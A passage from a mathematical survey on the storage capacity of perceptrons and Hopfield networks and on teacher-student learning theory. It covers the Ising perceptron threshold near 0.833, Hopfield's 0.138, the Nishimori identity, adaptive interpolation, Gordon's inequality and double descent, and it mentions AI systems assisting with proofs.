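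Approximate message passing (AMP) solves these equations by iteration. It starts from a simple guess, alternates between the two equations and uses the previous iterate in each correction term. Erwin Bolthausen, and separately Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari, proved that after any fixed number of steps the arguments of $\tanh$ and $F$ are distributed like Gaussian variables with computable variances. For the perceptron these variances settle at the solution of

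$$q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\sqrt\psi\,z),\qquad \psi=\alpha\,\mathbb E_zF(\sqrt q\,z)^2 .$$

These are also the conditions under which the derivatives of Krauth and Mézard's formula vanish. At the predicted capacity, $q\approx0.564$ and $\psi\approx2.576$.

### Proving that solutions exist below 0.833

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that solutions exist for every $\alpha$ below the predicted capacity if an explicit function behaves as its plot suggests. They fixed the output of a bounded number of message-passing steps, then counted solutions. Fixing this output imposes linear equations on the patterns, so they remain Gaussian.

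Ding and Sun counted only solutions with prescribed inner products with the iterates, which is enough for a lower bound. The conditional expected number of these solutions is about $e^{NS(\alpha)}$, the replica prediction. The second moment counts pairs of solutions. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between two solutions after subtracting their common average. Pairs with $\lambda=0$ behave as if they were independent and contribute the square of the first moment. The numerical condition is that a function $\mathscr S(\lambda)$ is negative for all $\lambda$ other than 0 and 1, so no other pairs dominate. Under this condition, the second moment is within a constant factor of the squared first moment, and solutions exist with a probability that does not tend to zero.

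Showing that a solution exists with positive probability does not establish a capacity, which requires that probability to tend to 1. For ±1 patterns, Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, proved that the probability drops from near 1 to near 0 within a range of $\alpha$ whose width, relative to the threshold, tends to 0 as $N$ grows. If the probability stays above some constant for every $\alpha$ below 0.833, it must therefore tend to 1 there. Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun extended this to Gaussian and other patterns, and showed that the threshold does not depend on the distribution. The proved bound on the relative width is $(\log\log N)^{-1/10}$ for large $N$, which shrinks so slowly that it is still about 0.9 at a million weights.

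### Planting the average instead of a solution

A proof of an upper bound must rule out every solution, including those whose inner products with the message-passing iterates are unusual. If one fixes $k$ steps of message passing, calculating the expected number of solutions requires solving an optimisation problem whose number of variables grows with $k$, and nobody knows how to solve it.

Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, used a planted model that reverses the usual order by choosing the TAP solution before the patterns. The model first draws vectors $m$ and $n$ with the predicted distribution of entries, then draws the patterns conditional on $m$ and $n$ solving the TAP equations. For fixed $m$ and $n$ these equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns stay Gaussian. Computing the expected number of weight vectors that store the patterns then requires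 optimising over only two variables, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Each pair $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ describes a group of weight vectors whose average at a position with field $x$ is $\tanh(\lambda_1x+\lambda_2\tanh x)$, which equals the corresponding entry of $m$ when the pair is $(1,0)$.

The planted model is useful only if it resembles the real one. If every set of patterns had exactly one TAP solution, it would matter little whether one drew the patterns or the TAP solution first. Huang proved an approximate version of this for slightly perturbed equations. Message passing finds a solution with the predicted distribution of entries, and the expected number of such solutions is $1+o(1)$. It follows that for any event $E$ that depends on the patterns,

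$$\mathbb P(E)\le C\sup_{m,n}\mathbb P(E\mid m,n\text{ solve the TAP equations})^{1/2}+e^{-cN}.$$

For $\alpha>0.833$, the planted probability that the perceptron can store all the patterns tends to zero if a function $\mathcal S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ is nowhere positive. Huang had numerical evidence that the function is nowhere positive, but no proof. Shortly before, Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov had proved an unconditional upper bound of 0.847 on the capacity.

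### The computer-assisted verification

Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (July 2026). The capacity of the ±1 perceptron is therefore Krauth and Mézard's constant, which lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The theorem covers Gaussian patterns, ±1 patterns and others with similarly light tails.

The verification uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. To prove that a function is negative on a region, the computer divides the region into cells and checks that the interval computed for each cell lies below zero. This method is hard to apply to Huang's condition because the region is the whole plane and the function approaches zero far from the origin. Shmalo replaced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with two averages of the corresponding weights, which confines the problem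 to a bounded convex set.

The function is zero at its maximum, so no cell around that point can pass the test. Near the maximum, Shmalo proved that an upper bound on the function is concave along every straight line leaving that point. The bound and its slope are zero at the start of each line, so the bound cannot become positive. For Ding and Sun's condition, some constants in an early version of their paper failed the interval check near $\lambda=1$, and the new proof replaces that part of the argument.

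Two AI systems did most of the work in long unattended sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 devised the main mathematical steps and wrote most of the code. OpenAI's Codex audited the proof, repaired parts of it and completed the final runs. Cross-checks during the project found a wrong error bound and a wrong sign in the formulas. Interval arithmetic could not have detected either error, because it guarantees only that the given formulas are evaluated correctly.

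For this model the replica-symmetric formula is right up to the capacity, and Parisi's hierarchy of overlaps does not appear.

### Solutions with no neighbours

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions are far apart. In 2013 and 2014 Haiping Huang, Yoshiyuki Kabashima and a co-author made the more precise prediction that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to $N$, however few patterns there are. Gong and Li proved this in October 2026. They showed that for every $\alpha>0$ there are positive constants $\delta$ and $c$ such that, with probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions differ from every other solution in more than $\delta N$ weights.

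The fraction of solutions with a close neighbour is hard to estimate because its denominator, the total number of solutions $Z$, depends on the same patterns as the solutions themselves. Gong and Li avoid estimating $Z$ by making the number of patterns random, with a Poisson distribution of mean $P$. If we classify each pattern by the set of weight vectors that store it, the Poisson distribution makes the numbers of patterns in the different classes independent.

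Now suppose that $\sigma$ is a solution. This rules out patterns that exclude $\sigma$ but leaves the numbers in all other classes unaffected. Each further pattern can only remove solutions, so it can only raise $1/Z$ and can only lower the chance that a neighbour $\tau$ survives. By the FKG inequality, quantities that respond in opposite directions to independent variables are negatively correlated. The factor $1/Z$ therefore separates from the survival of $\tau$ and later drops out of the sum. Returning to a fixed number of patterns costs a factor of only $3\sqrt P$, and the expected fraction of solutions with a neighbour within distance $r$ is at most

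$$3\sqrt P\;\max_\sigma\sum_{\tau}e^{-P\Delta(\sigma,\tau)/2},$$

where the sum runs over all $\tau$ within distance $r$ of $\sigma$, and $\Delta$ is the probability that a random pattern is stored by exactly one of them.

For Gaussian patterns, $\Delta$ is the angle between $\sigma$ and $\tau$ divided by $\pi$. If they differ in $k$ weights, $\Delta$ is at least $\frac2\pi\sqrt{k/N}$. Each such $\tau$ contributes at most $e^{-\alpha\sqrt{kN}/\pi}$, and there are at most $(eN/k)^k$ of them. When $k/N$ is small, the exponential factor more than offsets the number of such $\tau$. At half a pattern per weight ($\alpha=1/2$), this holds up to $k/N\approx0.0003$, or 300 changed weights in a million.

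In the symmetric perceptron, where the condition is $|g^\mu\cdot w|/\sqrt N\le\kappa$, all of this is easier. Reversing every weight turns a solution into another solution, so the average solution is zero and there is no random centre to locate. Ordinary first and second moments determine the capacity, which is

$$\frac{\log2}{-\log\mathbb P(|z|\le\kappa)},$$

or about 1.816 at $\kappa=1$. Will Perkins and Changji Xu, and separately Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly, had already proved the isolation of typical solutions there. Their proofs compare the model with one that has a planted solution, which requires $Z$ to be close to its mean. In the original perceptron $Z$ is exponentially smaller than its mean.

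Algorithms can find solutions even though most solutions are isolated. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, study algorithms that must fix the weights one at a time, using only the pattern entries for the current weight and those already fixed. They prove that such algorithms can succeed up to a threshold between 0.327 and 0.367. The best earlier guarantee for any efficient algorithm was 0.1. Combining their theorem with another recent result, Gong and Li show that algorithms whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly nearly always end at one of the rare solutions that have neighbours.

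### Hopfield's network and the value 0.138

Hopfield's network uses a simple rule, $J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu$, to fix the couplings, without searching for the best ones. Gabrié and colleagues explain that a search over all couplings would reduce to one perceptron problem per neuron. Gardner's result then gives a maximum of two patterns per neuron if the couplings need not be symmetric.

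Interference between patterns limits Hopfield's rule. When the network is in the first pattern, the field on neuron $i$ is $\xi_i^1$, which has the right sign, plus interference from the other patterns that is nearly Gaussian with variance $\alpha$. The field has the wrong sign at a fraction $\Psi(1/\sqrt\alpha)$ of the neurons, about 0.4% at $\alpha=0.138$. If no errors are allowed, the network can store at most about $N/(2\log N)$ patterns, or some 540 for 10,000 neurons. Allowing a few errors means the number can be proportional to $N$, but the wrong neurons disturb the others and the errors may spread.

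Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used replicas in 1985 to find where this process ends. At zero temperature, their replica-symmetric equations reduce to

$$\sqrt{2\alpha}=\frac{\operatorname{erf}(y)}{y}-\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-y^2},$$

where $\operatorname{erf}(y)$ is the overlap between the final state and the pattern. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.525, so there is no solution for $\alpha>0.138$. The predicted share of wrong neurons is 0.1% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.6% at the capacity. Beyond it, the network loses all its patterns at once. In *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026), the remedy is one that Parisi proposed in 1986, which limits the size of each coupling so that new patterns gradually erase old ones. In Parisi's simulations, the latest $0.04N$ patterns stayed retrievable.

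Breaking replica symmetry hardly changes the calculated storage capacity. In 1986 Andrea Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund reported about 0.144 with one step of breaking. Helmut Steffan and Reimer Kühn could not reproduce this in 1994 and found 0.13819 with one or two steps, compared with 0.13791 for the symmetric solution. The correction is small because retrieval states should break the symmetry only at extremely low temperatures. A formula for small $\alpha$ in Ali, Boursier and colleagues (2026), *Free energy of the Hopfield model*, gives a temperature of about 0.001 for $\alpha=0.1$.

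### Energy barriers around the patterns

Charles Newman proved in 1988 that the network can store a number of patterns proportional to $N$. He showed that every configuration that differs from a stored pattern in exactly a fraction $\delta$ of the neurons has higher energy than the pattern, by an amount proportional to $N$. These configurations form a barrier around the pattern. A network that starts at the pattern and flips single neurons only to lower its energy can never cross this barrier, so it ends with fewer than $\delta N$ errors.

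Counting gives a bound. For a fixed set of $\delta N$ reversed neurons, the stored pattern raises the energy by $2\delta(1-\delta)N$, but interference from the other patterns can cancel this increase. At $\alpha=0.056$ and $\delta=0.002$, the probability of cancellation is at most $e^{-0.01449N}$, and there are about $e^{0.01443N}$ such sets. The product tends to zero as $N$ grows, so the barrier exists. At $\alpha=0.057$, the same count fails for $\delta=0.002$. Newman's published value is 0.056. Dasha Loukianova raised it to 0.071, and Talagrand to about 0.08.

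In *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (2000), Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved that a stable state near the pattern exists with probability tending to 1 for $\alpha\le0.113$, the highest value proved so far. For small $\alpha$, their relation between load and errors agrees with the replica result. Feng and Tirozzi had earlier claimed a proof that contradicted the replica prediction, but *Comment on "Capacity of the Hopfield model"* showed that the proof was wrong.

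### The free energy, and why it does not settle 0.138

Other theorems concern the Gibbs measure. If the number of patterns per neuron tends to zero, the free energy is that of an ordinary mean-field magnet, a result that Anton Bovier and Véronique Gayrard review in *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models*. They proved in *The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model* that, at low temperature and for small positive $\alpha$, the Gibbs measure concentrates near the patterns. Talagrand proved that the replica-symmetric solution is correct at high temperature, $\beta(1+\sqrt\alpha)<1$, and also at low temperature for small enough $\alpha$ if a weak field favours one pattern.

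Outside such regions, mathematicians could not even show that the free energy converges. In *The infinite volume limit of the Hopfield neural networks* (2024), Elena Agliari, Adriano Barra and co-authors proved convergence by assuming that the order parameters do not fluctuate. In October 2026, Barra and Durante removed this assumption in *Existence of the thermodynamic limit for the Hopfield model* and proved convergence at every load and temperature. The AI models Claude and ChatGPT generated the proofs under Barra and Durante's guidance.

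Within weeks, *The solution of the Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns* (Camilli, Contucci and Mingione, 2026) gave the value of the limit for Gaussian pattern entries. A proof outline appeared in October, with full details to follow. A Gaussian integral introduces one hidden variable per pattern and turns the network into a bipartite spin glass, whose covariance is not convex. Replica symmetry is broken in the Gaussian case at every temperature below $1+\sqrt\alpha$, so the replica-symmetric free energy of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky is strictly too high. This network also retrieves no patterns. Rotating all the patterns does not change their distribution, so no single pattern stands out and the overlap spreads over all of them.

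With ±1 patterns, a configuration can align with one pattern. Ali and colleagues showed that only finitely many hidden variables can be large, that one can replace the patterns belonging to all the others by Gaussian ones, and that keeping a single ±1 pattern is enough. Up to a constant, the limiting free energy is

$$F(\alpha,\beta)=\max_{0\le h\le\beta}\Big[F^{\mathrm G}(\alpha,\beta;h)-\frac{h^2}{2\beta}\Big],$$

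where $F^{\mathrm G}$ is the free energy with Gaussian patterns and a uniform field $h$. The field represents the pull of the one retained pattern. If the maximum is at $h=0$, the ±1 network has the same free energy as the Gaussian one, which cannot retrieve. They prove that the two free energies differ at low temperature when $\alpha<(\pi-2)^2/8\pi\approx0.052$. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky had predicted that retrieval states have the lowest energy up to about 0.05.

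Between that value and 0.138, the replica theory predicts that retrieval states are only metastable. Their energy exceeds that of the spin-glass states by an amount proportional to $N$, so they contribute an exponentially small share of the partition function. A network that starts near a pattern still stays there, but these states do not affect the free energy. A formula for the free energy at every load therefore does not determine the capacity. Proving that the capacity is 0.138 would require showing that local minima near the patterns exist up to this load and disappear beyond it. No such proof appears to exist as of late 2026, and the evidence that memories survive between 0.113 and 0.138 comes from replica calculations and simulations.

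## Learning from a teacher, 2001 to 2026

Mathematicians needed 37 years to prove the replica formula for the capacity of the ±1 perceptron with random labels. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the corresponding formula for labels supplied by a teacher network, and did so for a family of single-layer models. The teacher problem is easier because, when the student knows the teacher's model and the distribution of its weights, the teacher's weights are statistically indistinguishable from a sample from the student's posterior distribution.

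### The teacher as one more replica

Suppose the teacher's weights $w^*$ are drawn at random from a distribution called the prior, and the teacher labels random inputs. Let $D$ be the inputs and their labels. A student who knows the prior and the labelling rule can use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, the distribution of $w^*$ given $D$. In the Bayes-optimal case, the student's Gibbs measure is this posterior.

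There are two equivalent ways to generate the pair $(w^*,D)$. One can draw $w^*$ first and then the data, or draw the data first and then $w^*$ from the posterior. In the second order, $w^*$ is a draw from the posterior, just like the student's own samples $w^1,w^2,\dots$ Hence, for every bounded function $f$,

$$\mathbb E\langle f(D,w^1,w^2,\dots)\rangle=\mathbb E\langle f(D,w^*,w^2,\dots)\rangle .$$

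This is the Nishimori identity. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) traces it to a symmetry of certain spin glasses that Hidetoshi Nishimori studied and presented in a 2001 book. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier, 2019) gives the short proof above and says that physicists use the name loosely, since the original identity also relied on that symmetry.

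A hidden coin illustrates the identity. Let $w^*$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the student see a report of it that is right 80% of the time. A posterior sample then agrees with the report 80% of the time. Two samples agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, and so do a sample and the true value. If the student wrongly believes that the report is 90% reliable, two samples agree with probability 0.82, but a sample matches the true value with probability only 0.74. The identity therefore requires the student to have the right model of how the data were generated.

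The overlap between a student and the teacher therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between two students. If the mean overlap is $q$ and the teacher's weights have mean square $\rho$, the average of the student's samples has a mean squared error of $\rho-q$ per weight, the lowest any method can achieve.

### Why the overlap settles on one value

In the SK model at low temperature, the overlap takes many values. The Nishimori identity rules this out for a Bayes-optimal student, up to a small perturbation. Take ±1 weights and give the student a faint extra look at each one, $y_i=\sqrt\varepsilon\,w_i^*+z_i$, where the $z_i$ are standard Gaussian variables. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the mean overlap with the teacher, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the weights under the posterior. Gaussian integration by parts and the identity give

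$$\frac{dm}{d\varepsilon}=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

Since $m$ cannot exceed 1, the integral of the right-hand side over any interval of $\varepsilon$ is at most 1. On an interval of width $\delta$, the quantity $k=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2$ therefore averages at most $1/(N\delta)$. It also controls the overlap of two students. Writing $\langle w_iw_j\rangle=C_{ij}+\langle w_i\rangle\langle w_j\rangle$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

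$$\langle R_{1,2}^2\rangle-\langle R_{1,2}\rangle^2=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(C_{ij}^2+2C_{ij}\langle w_i\rangle\langle w_j\rangle\big)\le k+2\sqrt k .$$

For most values of $\varepsilon$, the overlap hardly varies within one sample when $N$ is large. Bounding the variation between samples takes a second argument, which resembles the proof of the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities. The extra observation changes the free energy by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so one can let $\varepsilon$ go to zero as $N$ grows. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (2023) sketches a similar argument.

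No step of the proof requires high temperature, strong noise or few examples, so replica symmetry holds for all parameters. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier and Panchenko, 2020) extends the result to quantities that involve any number of students at once. These quantities were the obstacle for spin glasses on sparse graphs, but here they also concentrate if the free energy does.

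### An interpolation that adapts to the overlap

Overlap concentration does not by itself give the free energy. Barbier and Macris (2017), in *The adaptive interpolation method*, derived it by modifying Guerra's interpolation. Their simplest example is a hidden vector $w^*$ that one observes only through a noisy matrix,

$$W_{ij}=\frac{w_i^*w_j^*}{\sqrt N}+\frac{z_{ij}}{\sqrt\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the signal. For ±1 entries, the posterior weights are those of an SK model at $\beta=\sqrt\lambda$ with an extra pull towards $w^*$. Without the pull, replica symmetry breaks for $\lambda>1$.

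Now let $t$ run from 0 to 1. At $t$, the student sees the matrix with signal strength $\lambda(1-t)$, and also sees each $w_i^*$ directly, through Gaussian noise, with signal strength $\lambda\int_0^tm(s)\,ds$. The function $m$ is still free. Let $F_N$ be the free energy per entry, with $Z$ normalised so that $F_N=0$ at $\lambda=0$, and let $R_*$ be the overlap of a student with $w^*$. Differentiating along the path and using the Nishimori identity gives, up to an error of order $1/N$,

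$$F_N=\psi\Big(\lambda\int_0^1m\,dt\Big)-\frac\lambda4\int_0^1m^2\,dt+\frac\lambda4\int_0^1\mathbb E_t(R_*-m)^2\,dt,$$

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E_z\log\cosh(\sqrt r\,z+r)-\frac r2 .$$

The square has a plus sign here, not the minus sign it has in Guerra's identity, because the signal contributes twice as much as the noise and with the opposite sign. The Nishimori identity lets both contributions be written in terms of the same quantity. With constant $m$, dropping the square gives a lower bound on $F_N$, and maximizing over $m$ gives the best such bound.

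For the upper bound, Barbier and Macris choose $m(t)$ equal to the mean overlap at $t$. This is possible because the overlap at $t$ depends only on the part of the path already laid down. The last integral is then a variance, which vanishes because the overlap concentrates. By convexity, $\int m^2$ is at least $(\int m)^2$, so the remaining terms cannot exceed the same maximum. The two bounds meet:

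$$\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N=\max_{m\ge0}\Big[\psi(\lambda m)-\frac{\lambda m^2}{4}\Big].$$

For $\lambda\le1$ the maximum is at $m=0$, and the matrix reveals essentially nothing about $w^*$. At $\lambda=2$ a posterior sample has an overlap of about 0.62 with $w^*$, up to an overall sign that the matrix does not determine.

Comparing this model with the original replica calculation shows why the symmetric formula holds here. Hiding a vector in the matrix multiplies the probability of each matrix by $Z/\mathbb EZ$, where $\mathbb E$ is the average without a hidden vector. The free energy with a hidden vector is therefore the slope of $\frac1N\log\mathbb EZ^n$ at $n=1$, whereas the original calculation takes the slope at $n=0$. For the SK model, Talagrand had proved the symmetric formula for all real $n\ge1$.

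*Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (2016) had already proved the matrix result by a longer route, and *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (2016) covers matrices built from any fixed number of hidden vectors. Barbier and Macris also cite a theorem that other kinds of noise give the same limit if $\lambda$ is set to the information that one entry carries about a weak signal. This makes the formula useful for finding communities in networks, which Montanari treats as a spin-glass problem. In a network of 10,000 people where half of all pairs are linked, $\lambda=1$ corresponds to linking probabilities of 0.505 within each of two equal groups and 0.495 between them. If the difference is smaller, no method does noticeably better than guessing.

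### The perceptron threshold

The theorem of Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues covers generalised linear models, in which each label is a function, possibly random, of one weighted sum of the inputs. With $P=\alpha N$ examples, the free energy converges to

$$\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\;\inf_{r\ge0}\Big[\psi(r)+\alpha\,L(q)-\frac{rq}2\Big].$$

The function $\psi$ describes estimating a single weight from a noisy observation of it, as before but with a general prior. The function $L(q)$ is the average log-probability that the student assigns to a new label when the overlap is $q$. Physicists had used the replica method to derive special cases of this formula from 1989 onwards.

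The interpolation needs a separate free function for each of $q$ and $r$. The error term is a product of two deviations and may have either sign, as in the bipartite spin glass. Here, however, one can choose the path so that one factor is the overlap's deviation from its mean, and this deviation vanishes.

For a ±1 teacher whose labels are signs, the theorem gives the typical number of students that fit all the data. The logarithm of this number, divided by $N$, tends to the maximum over $q$ of $A(q)-\alpha B(q)$, where

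$$A(q)=\min_{r\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_z\log\big[2\cosh(\sqrt r\,z+r)\big]-\frac{r(1+q)}2\Big\},$$

$$B(q)=-2\,\mathbb E_z\,\Psi(uz)\log\Psi(uz),\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac q{1-q}},$$

and $\Psi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. $B(q)$ is the average information in one new label. At $q=1$ both functions are zero, which corresponds to the teacher alone. Other students survive as long as $\alpha$ is below the largest value of $A/B$:

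| Overlap $q$ | $A(q)$ | $B(q)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.475 | 1.223 |
| 0.680 | 0.501 | 0.403 | 1.244 |
| 0.769 | 0.424 | 0.343 | 1.235 |

The ratio peaks near $q=0.70$ at 1.245, the threshold Györgyi found in 1990. Barbier and colleagues quote 1.249, from a numerical evaluation without rigorous error bounds. Just below the threshold, a student drawn from the posterior misclassifies about 25% of new inputs, and a majority vote over all such students misclassifies about 18%. Above the threshold, both errors are zero in the limit. Haussler and colleagues' counting argument could guarantee zero error only from 1.448.

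Learning the rule in reasonable time takes more examples. Barbier and colleagues compared the optimal error with that of approximate message passing, whose performance follows from the same function of $q$ and $r$. The algorithm stops at a local maximum when $\alpha$ is below about 1.493, and they conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better. For a teacher with Gaussian weights, some set to zero, there is no jump and message passing is optimal at every $\alpha$.

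The gap is wider for a teacher with ±1 weights whose label depends only on whether the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff in absolute value. If the cutoff makes both labels equally common, one example per weight is enough in principle, which is the minimum possible because each label carries at most one bit. Message passing needs about 1.566 examples per weight. A standard network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more data.

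The theorem requires the input entries to be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded third moment, but they need not be Gaussian. The labels must be discrete or carry a little Gaussian noise. The student must also know the prior and the labelling rule, and Barbier and colleagues state that the formula fails otherwise.

### A few hidden units

In *The committee machine* (2018), Aubin, Maillard and colleagues extended the approach to two-layer networks with a fixed number $K$ of hidden units. The teacher's label is the majority vote of $K$ perceptrons, and the student has the same architecture. Each hidden unit of the student can resemble each hidden unit of the teacher, so the order parameter is a $K\times K$ matrix of overlaps instead of a single overlap. The replica formula optimises over such matrices.

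In 2018, Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for the committee machine, a two-layer network, under a technical assumption. Barbier later showed in general that a small amount of side information makes the entire overlap matrix concentrate. His proof needed new ideas because the overlap matrix is not symmetric. The student's first unit may resemble the teacher's second unit more than the student's second resembles the teacher's first.

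The predictions of earlier replica work on these networks were hard to test because they came without an efficient algorithm with proved performance, according to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021). Aubin and colleagues supplied a message-passing algorithm that learns optimally for many parameter values. For others, its error is well above a level achievable from the data, which they take as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm succeeds there.

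### Students that minimise a loss

In practice, students rarely sample from a posterior. They usually choose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^P\ell\Big(y_\mu,\frac{x_\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt N}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal R(w_i),$$

where $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions and $\mathcal R$ penalises large weights. The minimiser is generally not distributed like the teacher, so the Nishimori identity does not apply. If both penalties are convex, convexity can take its place.

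The main tool is an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s. Let $G$ be a $P\times N$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, and let $g$ and $h$ be Gaussian vectors of lengths $P$ and $N$. For a continuous function $S$ and closed, bounded sets of $w$ and $u$, compare

$$\min_w\max_u\big[u^{\mathsf T}Gw+S(w,u)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\min_w\max_u\big[\|w\|\,g\cdot u+\|u\|\,h\cdot w+S(w,u)\big].$$

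The probability that the first falls below a number $c$ is at most twice the probability that the second is at most $c$. The second problem is much easier, because two vectors have replaced the matrix. The proof compares covariances, as Guerra's does. After adding one more Gaussian variable to the first expression, its covariance between $(w,u)$ and $(w',u')$ exceeds that of the second by

$$\big(\|u\|\|u'\|-u\cdot u'\big)\big(\|w\|\|w'\|-w\cdot w'\big)\ge0 .$$

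Gardner's storage problem shows how the inequality works. With the patterns as the rows of $G$, a unit vector $w$ that stores them all with margin $\kappa$ exists exactly when

$$\min_{\|w\|=1}\;\max_{u\ge0,\,\|u\|=1}\;\sum_\mu u_\mu\big(\kappa-(Gw)_\mu\big)\le0 .$$

In the comparison problem, the best $u$ points along the positive part of $g+\kappa$, and the best $w$ points opposite to $h$. For large $N$ the value is about

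$$\sqrt N\Big(\sqrt{\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\max(z+\kappa,0)^2}-1\Big).$$

This is positive when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\mathbb E_z\max(z+\kappa,0)^2$, so for every $\kappa$ no solution exists beyond Gardner's capacity. For $\kappa\ge0$, the same step as in Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof makes the problem convex, and a 2015 theorem by Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi then gives the reverse inequality.

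For a general convex loss, one rewrites the minimisation in the same min–max form and treats the teacher's direction separately. This leaves an optimisation over a few numbers, such as the student's length and its overlap with the teacher. In the models solved so far, the resulting equations match those of the replica-symmetric calculation at zero temperature.

### Double descent

With squared loss, the minimiser has an explicit formula, and random-matrix theory gives the error directly. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the teacher is linear with weights of mean square 1, and the labels have noise of variance $s^2$. The student's weight vector is the one that minimises the squared training error, or the shortest such vector if there are several.

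If $P>N$, the noise adds an error of $s^2$ times the trace of an inverse Gaussian covariance matrix, and that trace has mean $N/(P-N-1)$. If $P<N$, the student fits the data exactly. The examples then span only $P$ of the $N$ directions, so the student misses a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the teacher's squared length, and noise adds $s^2P/(N-P-1)$. In the limit, the error on noiseless labels is

$$(1-\alpha)+\frac{s^2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ for }\alpha<1,\qquad \frac{s^2}{\alpha-1}\ \text{ for }\alpha>1 .$$

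For $s^2=0.1$ this gives the following values:

| Examples per weight | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The student's error on new examples falls, rises to a peak where the student can only just fit the training data, and falls again. Manfred Opper and colleagues calculated such a peak in 1990 with methods from statistical physics. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and drew attention to it in modern networks.

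The peak depends on how the student learns. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of $w$. If the constant of proportionality is $s^2$ and the teacher's weights are Gaussian, the solution is the posterior mean, so this student is Bayes-optimal. Its error at one example per weight is 0.27 instead of infinite. For other penalties, the error depends on the spectrum of the data matrix, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur determined in 1967.

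Random-feature regression adds a nonlinear hidden layer. The $M$ hidden units have fixed random weights, and ridge regression trains only the output weights. Song Mei and Montanari proved a formula for the full error curve when $M$, $P$ and the input dimension grow in proportion. With a weak ridge penalty, the error peaks at $M=P$, and the lowest error can occur at much larger $M$.

In this limit each hidden unit behaves like a linear unit with added noise. A rectified linear unit, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, acts like $0.40+0.50z$ plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.30. Federica Gerace and colleagues used this replacement in a replica calculation for general convex losses in 2020, and Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved that the replacement is valid. Such a network can therefore learn only the linear part of a target function when the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension.

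### Learning curves for kernels

Kernel regression replaces the random units by an infinite set of features with fixed strengths. Let $\eta_k$ be the strength of feature $k$, $c_k$ the target's coefficient on it, and $\Lambda_0$ the ridge penalty. The replica calculation first determines a number $\kappa_0$ from

$$P=\sum_k\frac{\eta_k}{\eta_k+\kappa_0}+\frac{\Lambda_0}{\kappa_0},$$

and then predicts that the mean squared error on new noisy labels is

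$$\frac{s^2+\sum_kc_k^2\big(\frac{\kappa_0}{\eta_k+\kappa_0}\big)^2}{1-\frac1P\sum_k\big(\frac{\eta_k}{\eta_k+\kappa_0}\big)^2}.$$

The student has learned the features with $\eta_k$ well above $\kappa_0$ but has barely learned those well below it. With $N$ equally strong features and no penalty, the formula reduces to the double-descent curve above, plus the noise $s^2$ in the new labels.

In 1999, Rainer Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky used replicas to show that kernel classifiers learn in stages. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, a student learns the degree-$k$ part of the target once the number of examples $P$ is of order $d^k/k!$. For $d=100$, that is about 100 examples for the linear part, 5,000 for the quadratic part and 170,000 for the cubic part. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan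 derived the general formula with replicas in 2020. Chen Cheng and Montanari proved it with explicit error bounds for a broad class of ridge problems in 2022, and Theodor Misiakiewicz and Basil Saeed extended the proof to kernels in 2024.

### Losses that are not convex

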